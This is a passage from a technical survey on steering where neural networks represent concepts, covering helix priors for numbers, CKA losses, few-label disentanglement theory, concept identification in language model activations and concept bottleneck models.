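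Multiplication is the clearest case of an internal target raising capability. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. With ordinary training, it got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. Both models learned the first and last digits of the answer but not the middle ones.

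The auxiliary target was the running sum that a person computes in long multiplication. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero. For answer digit k, the sum is

ĉₖ = (the sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1

The last digit of ĉₖ is the answer digit, and any remaining digits are the next carry. For 12 × 34, the sums are 2 × 4 = 8, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, where the added 1 is the carry from 10, so the answer is 408. Bai and colleagues added a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and penalized its squared error in predicting ĉₖ, and accuracy rose to 99%.

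The first-order formula can't capture this kind of benefit because it predicts the effect of only one training step. The task gradient alone had left the model on a plateau. Adding the auxiliary loss led it to a different solution, in which attention gathered the pairs of digits needed for each sum.

However, the supervision was strong. Every training example had eight exact targets, each a quantity from which the answer follows directly. The readout could also recover the sum from any direction, so the experiment shows the value of supervising what a network computes, but doesn't test the value of controlling where it represents the result. A label like "about biology" contains far less information about how to predict the next word, so there is less reason to expect a similar gain from choosing where the network represents biology.

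It is also unclear how long a network needs such help. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes how to test this by training a model with a label for every intermediate step, then grading only the final answers and checking whether the model still works step by step.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes Bai and colleagues' diagnosis that multiplication is hard because each answer digit depends on many distant input digits. Wei blames the pairing of a one-dimensional sequence with a transformer, and instead arranges the products of binary digits in a grid and repeatedly applies a 321-parameter network to small neighbourhoods. Trained on numbers of up to 6 bits, this network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. But it also learned from correct intermediate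 states. A transformer trained on the same grid and states predicted single steps perfectly but failed when it had to chain them.

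## Imposing the shape of a set of concepts during pretraining

Many concepts come in sets with a natural layout. The months form a circle, cities lie on a globe, and 47 comes between 46 and 48. A manifold prior is an auxiliary loss that pushes a network to represent the members of such a set in that layout. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a line, a circle or the surface of a sphere. Hong and colleagues tested manifold priors in language models with 53 million to 1.07 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on web text. These models are much more realistic than the colour networks, but the concepts are unusually easy to label, because a program can identify every number in a text without error.

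### A helix for numbers

The main target is a helix, which comes from research on finished models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent a number x by combining x itself with the points

(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

As x moves along a line, its point goes around a circle once every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, the angle gives the last digit, so 3 and 13 are both at 108°. Adding 4 rotates every point by 144°, which takes 3 from 108° to 252°, the position of 7. Adding a given number is therefore the same rotation from any starting number.

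Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J uses this shape by replacing its activation for a number with the closest point on the helix. For addition, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activation. For multiplication by 1.5, the increases were 5.2 and 7.9, so the helix leaves out more of what the model uses for multiplication than for addition.

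### Linear CKA

A manifold prior needs a measure of how closely a set of activations matches a target shape. Hong and colleagues use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. Let the rows of H be the activations of n items and the rows of F their target coordinates. After subtracting the average from every column, form two tables of dot products, K = HHᵀ and M = FFᵀ. Then

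CKA = (sum of KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ over all i and j) / (|K| |M|)

where |K| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, read as long vectors. The loss is 1 − CKA, averaged over the chosen layers.

For example, suppose the target puts the four seasons on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The table compares three sets of activations with this target. The first is the target rotated by a quarter turn and doubled in size. The second puts the seasons on a line at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The third is the target with summer and autumn swapped.

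| Dot product | Target | Turned and doubled | Line | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring or winter with itself | 1 | 4 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Summer or autumn with itself | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Spring and summer | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Spring and autumn | −1 | −4 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Spring and winter | 0 | 0 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Summer and autumn | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Summer and winter | −1 | −4 | −0.75 | 0 |
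| Autumn and winter | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −1 |
| **CKA with target** | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

For the line, the products with the target sum to 8, with 5 from seasons paired with themselves and 3 from the other pairs, after counting each of those pairs twice. The lengths of the two tables are 5 and √8, so CKA is 8/(5√8) = 0.57. The swapped version has exactly the right shape but scores only 0.50, because two seasons have switched places.

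Hong and colleagues first tried a simpler loss. They fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the target coordinates, then penalized the distance between the mapped activations and the target. This failed because a linear map can take 90 numbers in 4,096 dimensions to any target, even a shuffled one, so the loss did not constrain the shape. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that no measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map can distinguish representations with at least as many dimensions as examples. The same problem could affect any concept loss with a flexible readout and few labelled examples.

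*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that moving a single activation far from the others can push CKA close to zero, even if later layers don't use the direction in which it moved. A high CKA score doesn't guarantee a benefit. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to match the number geometry of the finished model. CKA with the finished model reached 0.99, but accuracy on addition was 4.4%, compared with 5.3% without the prior.

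### Pretraining with scarce arithmetic

In the main experiment, each training sequence of 512 tokens consisted of web text followed by one addition problem with numbers up to 999. These problems made up 2% of the tokens. Hong and colleagues applied the prior to the numbers being added, in two layers, from 5% to 40% of the way through training. They tested the models on held-out problems and averaged the accuracy over all of training. They also ran a version with 7% arithmetic.

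| Parameters | 2% arithmetic, no prior | 2%, helix | 7% arithmetic, no prior | 7%, helix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% | 66.1% | 88.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% | 66.5% | 90.0% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% | 57.5% | 89.7% |
| 1.07 billion | not run | not run | 53.3% | 89.4% |

Each figure is an average over eight seeds, and the helix did better than no prior in every paired comparison. The figures are also averaged over training, so models that learn earlier score higher, and the differences mainly reflect learning speed. When the 53-million-parameter model trained on four times as many tokens, its average without the prior rose to 68.7%, and the helix's advantage fell from 51.5 points to 16.5. With 7% arithmetic, the gain from the helix tends to grow with model size, but only because larger models without the prior do worse on a fixed 300 million tokens.

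An auxiliary loss can look good just because the learning rate suits it better. Hong and colleagues therefore chose a learning rate for each version separately, using four seeds, and repeated the comparison on four others. Tuning considerably helped the model without the prior, which averaged only 9.4% at the default rate in the 53-million-parameter experiment. The model with the helix prior led by 46.7 points on the seeds used for tuning and by 56.2 on the others, so choosing the learning rates on the first four seeds doesn't explain the gain.

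The method worsened language modelling only slightly. Prediction error in bits per byte rose by 0.6–0.9% after 300 million tokens, and Hong and colleagues detected no increase in the 53-million-parameter model after 1.2 billion tokens. They also tested models with 505 million parameters on five standard benchmarks at two learning rates and found one clear decline, of 0.6 points, in predicting the last word of a passage.

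Much of the prior's benefit comes from compensating for the tokenizer. OLMo-2 treats each number up to 999 as a single token, so nothing in the input indicates that 47 is four tens and seven units. With a separate token for each digit, the model without a prior reached 90% accuracy 6.6 times sooner, and adding the prior then helped little. The exact helix isn't essential. With whole-number tokens, a target with one circle per digit averaged 84.9%, compared with 88.2% for the helix.

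### When the shape is wrong

As a control, Hong and colleagues shuffled the helix, giving each number the coordinates of another without changing the helix's shape or the strength of the loss. In the 53-million-parameter model, this lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points with 2% arithmetic and by 23.6 points with 7%. The benefit therefore depends on giving each number the right coordinates.

A correct assignment can also harm a task that doesn't suit the shape. On the circle for T = 10, multiplying by 3 turns 1 by 72° (from 36° to 108°) but turns 2 by 144° (from 72° to 216°), so no single rotation works for every number. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B checkpoints on three operations at once, the helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12–21 points and lowered it on multiplication by 11–12. In a separate experiment, they applied the helix only to the second number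 in addition and subtraction problems, which reduced the harm to multiplication to 1–1.5 points. None of the targets they tried based on logarithms and prime factors improved multiplication on problems in the training format.

The target also has to make the relevant differences easy to read. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that a network's number representations can have strong periodic patterns without separating numbers by their remainders, such as odd from even. Hong and colleagues built a target with the patterns but not the separation, and it gave no gain in fine-tuning. A loss that rewarded only the separation gave 25–42% of the gain from the helix.

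Smaller experiments help explain which wrong assignments are harmful. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to compute (a + b) mod 97. Such a network memorizes its training problems quickly, but solves new ones only after thousands more passes through the data. Howe added a loss that pulled the activations of problems in the same group together and pushed the rest apart. Howe then tested two more groupings in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026).

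| Problems grouped by | Runs that solved new problems |
|---|---|
| No grouping loss | 10 of 10 |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Same tens for a and same tens for b | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| (a, b) with (b, a) only | 15 of 15 |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition but did little harm, probably because it needs the same periodic features as addition. Grouping by tens is just as orderly, but it can't be expressed with those features and was almost as harmful as random grouping. So a wrong label may be tolerable if the network can satisfy it with features the task already needs.

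The result in the last row is the closest to weak supervision. Only 31% of the training problems had a partner with the numbers reversed, yet this sparse grouping was more reliable than grouping by the correct answer. Runs with it were typically 2.7 times as fast as those without a grouping loss. However, every pair was correct, and Howe did not test approximate or noisy pairings.

### Timing and persistence

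Starting the helix prior at the first training step worked worse than starting it later. In these runs, the prior acted only on numbers in the web text and always ended at 40% of training. The 53-million-parameter model reached 90% accuracy after 86 million tokens when the prior started at 5% or 10% of training, 112 million when it started at 20%, and 126 million when it started at the first step. Starting at 5% also harmed language modelling about an eighth as much as starting at the first step. Hong and colleagues suggest that the prior adds little before the model has formed any representation of numbers. Starting later also meant applying the prior for less time, but the shorter duration alone would not easily explain the better results.

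In Howe's toy transformer, by contrast, applying the loss during the first 4% of training gave a 2.7-fold speedup over the baseline, while applying it for an equally long period immediately afterwards gave a 2.1-fold speedup. Applying it throughout gave only a 1.25-fold speedup and left two of ten runs unable to solve new problems. The results of both studies support using a limited window, but they differ on whether it should start at the first step.

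In fine-tuning, the best time to apply the helix prior depends on what the model can already do. The prior helped OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters while they were still learning addition, but reduced their accuracy once they could solve more than about 80% of the problems without it. Automatically switching the prior off when training accuracy passed 50% removed most of the harm in a 7-billion-parameter model.

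A shape imposed for only part of training may not last. Hong and colleagues kept 50 three-digit numbers out of the arithmetic training problems, so they appeared only in web text. With a prior on these numbers' embeddings, the model solved 94% of test problems containing one of them, compared with 21% without a prior. But within about 2,000 steps after the prior ended, training had overwritten the imposed coordinates and accuracy had fallen. In the colour autoencoder, red stayed in place after its concept losses ended, but only 75 steps remained, and the task used red throughout. A concept that the training task rarely uses may need its loss until training ends.

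A follow-up experiment with the prior still on gave good evidence that the model used the imposed coordinates. Hong and colleagues assigned held-out numbers the coordinates of other numbers. In seven of eight runs, the model then answered 94–99% of the problems as if each held-out number were the one whose coordinates it had been assigned.

### Six priors at once

Hong and colleagues also trained the 53-million-parameter model with six priors together. These were the helix, a lattice for physical dimensions, spheres for cities and countries, a torus for pairs of remainders modulo 6, and a grid for pairs of small integers. They compared it with a model trained without priors, using that model's best learning rate for each set of concepts.

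| Set | Average without priors | Average with six priors | Difference at end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 23.6% | 70.5% | +33.9 points |
| Physical dimensions | 47.3% | 81.2% | +30.7 |
| Cities | 86.3% | 92.6% | +3.7 |
| Countries | 89.3% | 95.1% | +3.7 |
| Torus | 63.0% | 85.0% | −3.0 |
| Grid | 41.0% | 60.6% | −1.6 |

For every set except numbers, the target encodes the answers. For example, the city task asks which of two cities is closer to a third, and the coordinates on the sphere determine the answer. These five results show that a model can use information supplied through the shape of its activations, but not that the shape helps it work out anything new. The two losses at the end disappeared when Hong and colleagues kept the priors on throughout.

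At 1.07 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 49.9 points on numbers and 45.0 on physical dimensions, with three seeds. Compared with models trained at the same learning rate, the six priors increased bits per byte by 0.3% at 190 million parameters, 1.4% at 505 million and 0.0% at 1.07 billion. There is no sign here that this increase gets steadily larger with model size.

Training the priors together also led the model to share representations between sets. In the 53-million-parameter model, removing three dimensions that carried torus answers lowered accuracy on physical dimensions by 44–46 points, compared with 1.5–5 points in a model trained with only the prior for physical dimensions. The test covered two pairs of runs, and Hong and colleagues planned it after seeing other results. Sharing seems to have helped the model learn, since it did 13.5 points better on physical dimensions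 than when trained with that prior alone. But sharing would make it harder to suppress one set without affecting the other.

### Few domains benefit from the shape alone

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on each of 36 domains, including weekdays, planets, emotions and animals, to test how far the approach extends. The prior imposed the target shape every time, with a CKA of at least 0.91. Ten of the 72 combinations of domain and checkpoint showed a robust gain, but in eight of them the target implied at least 99% of the answers. The other two gains were 41.6 points for numbers at the earlier checkpoint and 21.6 points for months at the later one.

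Four combinations showed robust harm, and a shuffled target was just as harmful, so the constraint itself seems to be the cause. The screen is more encouraging for placing concepts than for speeding up learning. It suggests that developers can impose a simple shape on many kinds of concept, usually without a clear loss of accuracy on the relevant task.

### A shape without a location

CKA ignores rotation, so a manifold prior doesn't determine where in activation space the shape lies. Two models trained with the same helix could represent it in orthogonal subspaces, and developers would still have to search for it after training.

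The loss doesn't prevent a second copy of the shape either. Suppose the model represents spring as (1, 0, 1, 0), summer as (0, 1, 0, 1), and the other two seasons as their negatives. Every dot product is then twice the target's, so CKA is exactly 1. Suppressing the first two coordinates would leave the circle of seasons intact in the other two. Adding the subspace loss from the colour experiments might solve both problems by confining the set to chosen dimensions, but Hong and colleagues did not try this.

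Their experiments also don't test weak labels. Every occurrence of the token "47" gets the coordinates of 47, so the labels have no missed cases or near misses. The shuffled target tests only the case where the whole assignment is wrong.

By a rough calculation, if a random share q of the items in a large set swap places, the corrupted target's CKA with the true one is about (1 − q)², because only pairs with both members in the right place still match. With 20% of the items misplaced, the CKA is 0.64. In pretraining with numbers from 10 to 99, three imperfect targets with a CKA of about 0.62 still raised average accuracy by 24–26 points, only 5–7 points less than the clean helix. But those targets (a noisy helix, a digit code and the number geometry of a larger model) all kept similar information about each number, so misplaced items could do more harm.

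Having few labelled examples could also lead the model to memorize them. In one fine-tuning experiment, Hong and colleagues imposed a circular shape on the states from which OLMo-2-7B predicts a weekday or month, using 96 prompts at a time. Drawing new prompts at every step improved accuracy on test problems. When they reused the same 96 prompts, the model memorized them, and test accuracy fell by 37.5 points on weekdays and 32 on months.

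## Supervised disentanglement: how few labels fix the axes

A manifold prior gives a set of concepts a shape but doesn't determine which coordinates represent it. Image researchers studied this problem in the late 2010s and called it disentanglement. They assumed that a few factors of variation generate each image. Shapes3D, a standard dataset of rendered scenes, has six: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, the object's size and shape, and the viewing angle. A representation is disentangled if separate coordinates track separate factors, so that changing only the object's size changes only one coordinate.

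### Why unlabelled data can't settle the axes

Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such a representation from images alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. The simplest case has two independent factors, say size z₁ and brightness z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is proportional to e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45°:

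u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new coordinates are also independent standard normal variables. Suppose a program g turns (z₁, z₂) into an image. A second program could take (u₁, u₂), convert them back to (z₁, z₂) and apply g. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies, but raising u₁ by 1 would raise both size and brightness by 0.71. An algorithm that receives only images can't distinguish the two programs, so whichever axes it chooses are wrong for at least one of them.

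This ambiguity in the data corresponds to the arbitrary orientation of a network's hidden space. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinitely many images don't resolve it. The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a density, including ones whose distribution changes under rotation. If the factors are uniform, for example, one can transform each into a normal variable, rotate, and transform each new coordinate back into a uniform one. The results are again independent and uniform, but each depends on all the original factors.

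Extra assumptions can make the right axes recoverable. For example, a classical theorem on independent component analysis guarantees that the factors can be recovered if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the data are a linear mixture of them. Real images might also have structure that favours the right axes. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods on seven datasets. They found that the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

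### A hundred labelled images

The same group then asked how many labels it takes. For *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019), they trained variational autoencoders on four image datasets. The middle layer of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate, of which there were ten here. The decoder reconstructs the image from a random draw, and a penalty keeps the draws close to a standard normal distribution. The researchers added a supervised term to the loss, with a weight γ:

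−γ × the sum over factors i of [yᵢ log σ(rᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(rᵢ))]

Here yᵢ is the value of factor i, scaled from 0 to 1, and rᵢ is the mean of coordinate i. This is the classification loss from the first section, with the i-th axis as the placed direction, except that yᵢ is a quantity rather than a probability. The term is lowest at rᵢ = −1.1 when yᵢ = 0.25 and at rᵢ = 0 when yᵢ = 0.5, so the values of the factor line up in order along the axis. A squared-error version worked significantly worse.

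Either 100 or 1,000 images had labels. A hundred images are 0.01% of dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, and 0.5% of Cars3D. The supervision was less scarce than these percentages make it look, because each labelled image normally came with the values of all its factors, or 500 values for 100 dSprites images. Training could also reuse the labelled images throughout its 300,000 steps.

The study compared two ways to use the labels. The first was to train models without labels, then use the labels to select the best model. The second was to train on 90% of the labelled images and select with the remaining 10%. The researchers trained 23,040 models the first way and 28,800 the second. They trained another 240 models on the labelled images alone, and these did worse than the models that also used unlabelled images, at least on SmallNORB, the dataset for which the main text shows this comparison.

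They also degraded the labels in several ways:

- Binned labels took at most five values per factor. (One factor in Cars3D, the type of car, has 183.)
- Noisy labels had a 10% chance of being random, separately for each factor.
- Partial labels covered only two randomly chosen factors.
- Shuffled labels kept the values of each factor distinct but scrambled their order.

The table shows how often training on the labels beat using them only to select a model, across randomly chosen datasets and disentanglement scores. The last two columns are for β-TCVAE, which penalizes statistical dependence between coordinates. For those columns, the researchers selected the unsupervised models by the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the best coordinate carries about a factor than the second-best does.

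| Labels | All methods, 100 images | β-TCVAE, 100 images | β-TCVAE, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 70.5% | 58.5% | 75.0% |
| Binned | 64.8% | 58.5% | 74.0% |
| Noisy | 67.5% | 63.3% | 72.9% |
| Partial | 50.0% | 37.0% | 68.8% |
| Shuffled order | not reported | 34.4% | 42.3% |

Each β-TCVAE figure has a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points, so the first three rows are hard to tell apart. The percentages compare two uses of the same labels, except that the shuffled labels were compared against selection with exact labels. They don't measure how good the representations were. In the scores themselves, the researchers found that binned, noisy and partial labels did not significantly harm either approach. They advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors accurately.

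That advice is sensible for images, but the label noise was mild. The random errors, at a rate of 10%, didn't depend on the image, so the experiment didn't test systematic errors, such as those of a labelling program that tags text as biology because its style is academic. The binned labels were coarse, but they still described the right image and kept the values in the right order.

Shuffling the order of the label values removed the advantage of training on labels, even though the loss was in principle just as easy to satisfy and the disentanglement scores ignore order. Part of the advantage survived when the researchers selected the unsupervised models by SAP, a different score that is less reliable with few labels. Hong and colleagues' shuffled helix failed in a similar way. An arbitrarily numbered label for one of twenty academic subjects would have this problem, but a label such as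 "about biology" would avoid it, because a concept that is simply present or absent has no order to get wrong.

The partial-label setting is the closest to concept placement, because developers would label a few concepts and leave the rest unlabelled. But the scores cover all the factors, so a model could have put both labelled factors exactly where they belonged and still scored poorly because the others were tangled. The researchers note that it isn't clear how to adapt the scores when only some factors matter.

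### What labels for one factor guarantee

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) addressed that case mathematically by splitting disentanglement into two properties. A coordinate meant for size is consistent if holding it fixed also holds the size fixed, however the other coordinates change. It is restricted to size if changing it alone changes only the size. Suppressing a concept changes one coordinate alone, so suppression without side effects needs that coordinate to be restricted to the concept.

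Labels for size guarantee only consistency, even if the model learns the joint distribution of images and labels perfectly. Shu and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. The data consist of an angle s₁ and a point (s₂, s₃) spread evenly over a disc. The learned model gets the angle exactly right, with z₁ = s₁, but rotates the point by that angle:

s₂ = cos(z₁) z₂ − sin(z₁) z₃ and s₃ = sin(z₁) z₂ + cos(z₁) z₃

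Rotating a disc leaves it unchanged, so the model's data and labels have exactly the right distribution. But changing z₁ from 0° to 90° while holding (z₂, z₃) at (1, 0) moves the point from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Correct labels for the angle can't expose this fault, however many there are, because the distribution already matches.

In practice, Shu and colleagues found that the two properties were strongly correlated across 864 models trained on Shapes3D, even though each model's supervision targeted only one. They attribute this to the solutions that these networks happen to favour, but don't explain why the networks favour them. Developers who label a single concept would be relying on the same tendency, which doesn't always hold. In the colour autoencoder, for example, deleting red's axis also destroyed cyan.

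Pairs of images that differ only in size can provide the missing guarantee. They tie the other factors to the other coordinates, which restricts the size coordinate to size. Together with labels for size, such pairs guarantee that size is disentangled. Guarantees also combine. If one source of supervision makes a pair of coordinates consistent with size and shape, and another does the same for shape and colour, then the coordinate they share is consistent with shape alone. Consistency for every factor separately is enough to disentangle them all.

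### Supervision by comparison

Pairs can be easier to collect than labels. People can match photographs of different people wearing the same glasses without knowing a name for the style, or say which of two objects is larger without measuring either. Shu and colleagues prove that both kinds of comparison guarantee consistency, as labels do, but leave more freedom than labels do in how the coordinate represents the factor.

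| Supervision | What it fixes | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Values of one factor | The factor's coordinate and its scale | Whether the coordinate also changes other factors |
| Pairs that share the factor | The factor's coordinate | The same, plus any one-to-one rescaling |
| Which of two examples has more of it | The factor's coordinate and its order | The same as for values, plus any increasing rescaling |
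| Pairs that differ only in the factor | That the coordinate changes nothing else | Whether other coordinates also affect the factor |
| Pairs that share unknown factors | A separate coordinate for every factor | Which coordinate is which, plus any one-to-one rescaling |

The last row comes from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020). Its training data were pairs of images, like two nearby frames of a video, that differed in some factors and shared the rest, with no labels for which factors changed. The paper proves that such pairs are enough to disentangle the factors if the factors are independent and continuous, the number that change is known, and, for each factor, two sets of shared factors can overlap in that factor alone. The proof also assumes unlimited data.

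Their algorithm doesn't need to know how many factors changed between the two images. It encodes both images and measures how far the encodings differ on each coordinate. It then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest difference, and averages the two encodings on every coordinate whose difference is below it. For example, with differences of 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.55, so the algorithm treats the third coordinate as changed and gives both images the same values on the others. Across five datasets, models trained this way were consistently better disentangled than 9,000 unsupervised ones, and did best when few factors changed.

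Labels that are correct but incomplete can make disentanglement worse. An older method takes a label naming one factor that changed and assumes that all the others stayed the same. When several factors had changed but the label named only one, the method's disentanglement got worse, especially on datasets with more factors. The algorithm that estimates which factors changed, without labels, avoided this problem. A text label such as "these passages differ in topic" would nearly always be incomplete in the same way.

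For concept placement, not knowing which coordinate is which is a serious gap, because a developer who wants biology on axis 7 can't ask for it with unnamed pairs. Matching finished axes to names takes some labels, but perhaps not many. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that a sufficient number of labelled examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors d. In the simplest version of their bound, it is proportional to

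1 + √(8 log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of an error. For δ = 0.05, this is 50 with ten factors and 109 with 10,000, so a thousandfold increase in factors only about doubles the labels.

The bound assumes that someone has already found the right axes and that no two of them have a correlation above about 0.07. Fokkema and colleagues' estimator tolerated higher correlations in tests, but its results depended heavily on the quality of the axes. On a synthetic dataset with ten factors, 20 labelled examples were enough to match essentially every axis from one representation-learning method. With another method's axes, 20 examples left 41% mismatched, and 1,000 examples reduced that to 2%.

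### Concepts in language model activations

Researchers have since moved most of this theory from images to language models, usually applying it to models that are already trained. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. It assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, so the difference between two texts' activations depends linearly on the concepts that changed. The autoencoder reconstructs these differences from as few concept changes as possible.

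Sparse changes make it possible to identify the axes, which was impossible in the rotated Gaussian example. Suppose each pair differs in one of two concepts, so the changes are multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 1). After a 45° turn, these become multiples of (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which have two non-zero numbers each instead of one. The right axes are therefore the ones that describe the changes with the fewest non-zero numbers. Joshi and colleagues prove that their method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale. Their proof allows the concepts to be correlated but requires that no two always change together.

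They tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between the recovered dimensions and the true concepts, where 1 is perfect.

| Data | Pairs without concept labels | Existing sparse autoencoder | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
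| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The pairs did better than labels when the researchers controlled which concepts varied. On real text, labels did better every time, and by a wide margin for refusal and sycophancy, the concepts closest to those safety researchers would want to place. Joshi and colleagues suggest that random pairs would work in practice, but these results don't show that, because the pairs came from benchmarks that other researchers had built to contrast particular concepts.

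Labels for a model's behaviour are another substitute for concept labels. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, sorts prompts by how a language model responds and looks for the smallest internal change that would move a prompt from one group to another. The proof requires that, for every concept, two groups differ in that concept alone. On synthetic data with two or three concepts, the recovered dimensions had a correlation of 0.89–0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.60–0.86 for methods without this constraint. The paper also applies the method to refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, where nobody can check the assumption.

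*AlignSAE* (2025) is closer to placement. It takes a sparse autoencoder already trained on a language model's activations and fine-tunes it with a loss that ties each concept on a predefined list to a dedicated feature. This determines where the concept is represented in the autoencoder but not in the language model, which stays frozen.

The theory still has large gaps. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) replaces the usual assumption of unlimited data with explicit error bounds for finite samples. It also shows that the number of different interventions on the data needs to grow only logarithmically, even if nobody knows which factors each one changed. But *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) lists weak supervision as a future extension, and the guarantee in *I Predict Therefore I Am* covers only a language model's last layer. Developers would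 probably want to place a concept in an earlier layer, before the model has used it.

### From six factors to thousands

A hundred labelled images were often enough, which is encouraging, but the few-label results come from an easy setting. The images were small and had a handful of factors, which programmers had mostly varied independently. All information passed through a narrow middle layer, as in the colour autoencoder. By contrast, nobody can label every factor of a web page. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes earlier sets of text concepts, such as the four news categories world, sport, business and technology, as far too narrow for pretraining data.

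Correlation between concepts is a deeper problem than the number of concepts, because most of these methods push the coordinates to be independent. Suppose that biology and medicine are equally common in a corpus and often occur together, and let b and m measure how strongly each is present. The coordinates b + m and b − m are then uncorrelated, because their covariance is the variance of b minus the variance of m, which is zero. A loss that penalizes correlation will therefore be lower for these two mixtures than for b and m. Labels would have to counteract this pressure, whereas in the image experiments the labels and the loss mostly favored the same coordinates.

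*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that when factors such as object colour and viewing angle were correlated in Shapes3D, training on pairs of images that differed in one factor gave consistently better and often perfect disentanglement, however strong the correlation. A graphics program can change the viewing angle without changing the object's colour, but it is much harder to rewrite a biology passage so that only the topic changes, because the vocabulary, the typical sources and often the style change too. Joshi and colleagues' weaker condition requires only that two concepts sometimes change separately, but a passage's topic and its technical terms may rarely do so.

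## Concept bottlenecks and their sensitivity to wrong labels

The methods so far label some coordinates of a representation and usually let the network use the rest as it likes. A concept bottleneck model labels every coordinate of one layer. It predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then computes its output from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary image classifier into one by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to predict its concept. Each concept's direction is then one of the layer's coordinate axes, and the output has to depend on these directions because the rest of the network receives no other input.

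### Two losses and three ways to train

The model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the image into concept predictions, and a task predictor f turns those predictions into an answer. The concept loss compares g's predictions with the concept labels, and the task loss compares f's answer with the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the correct answers, using the labels themselves as f's input. When the model is in use, f receives g's predictions instead.
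- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then trains f on g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, using the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

The main test used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary classifier misidentified 17.5% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained bottleneck model, 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. For grading arthritis in knee x-rays, all three bottleneck versions did at least as well as the ordinary model. So a bottleneck can reduce capability, and the size of the loss depends on whether the listed concepts are enough for the task.

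Training on the concepts also made them easier to read from the network. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes fitted to the ordinary classifier got 9% wrong.

### Correcting a concept

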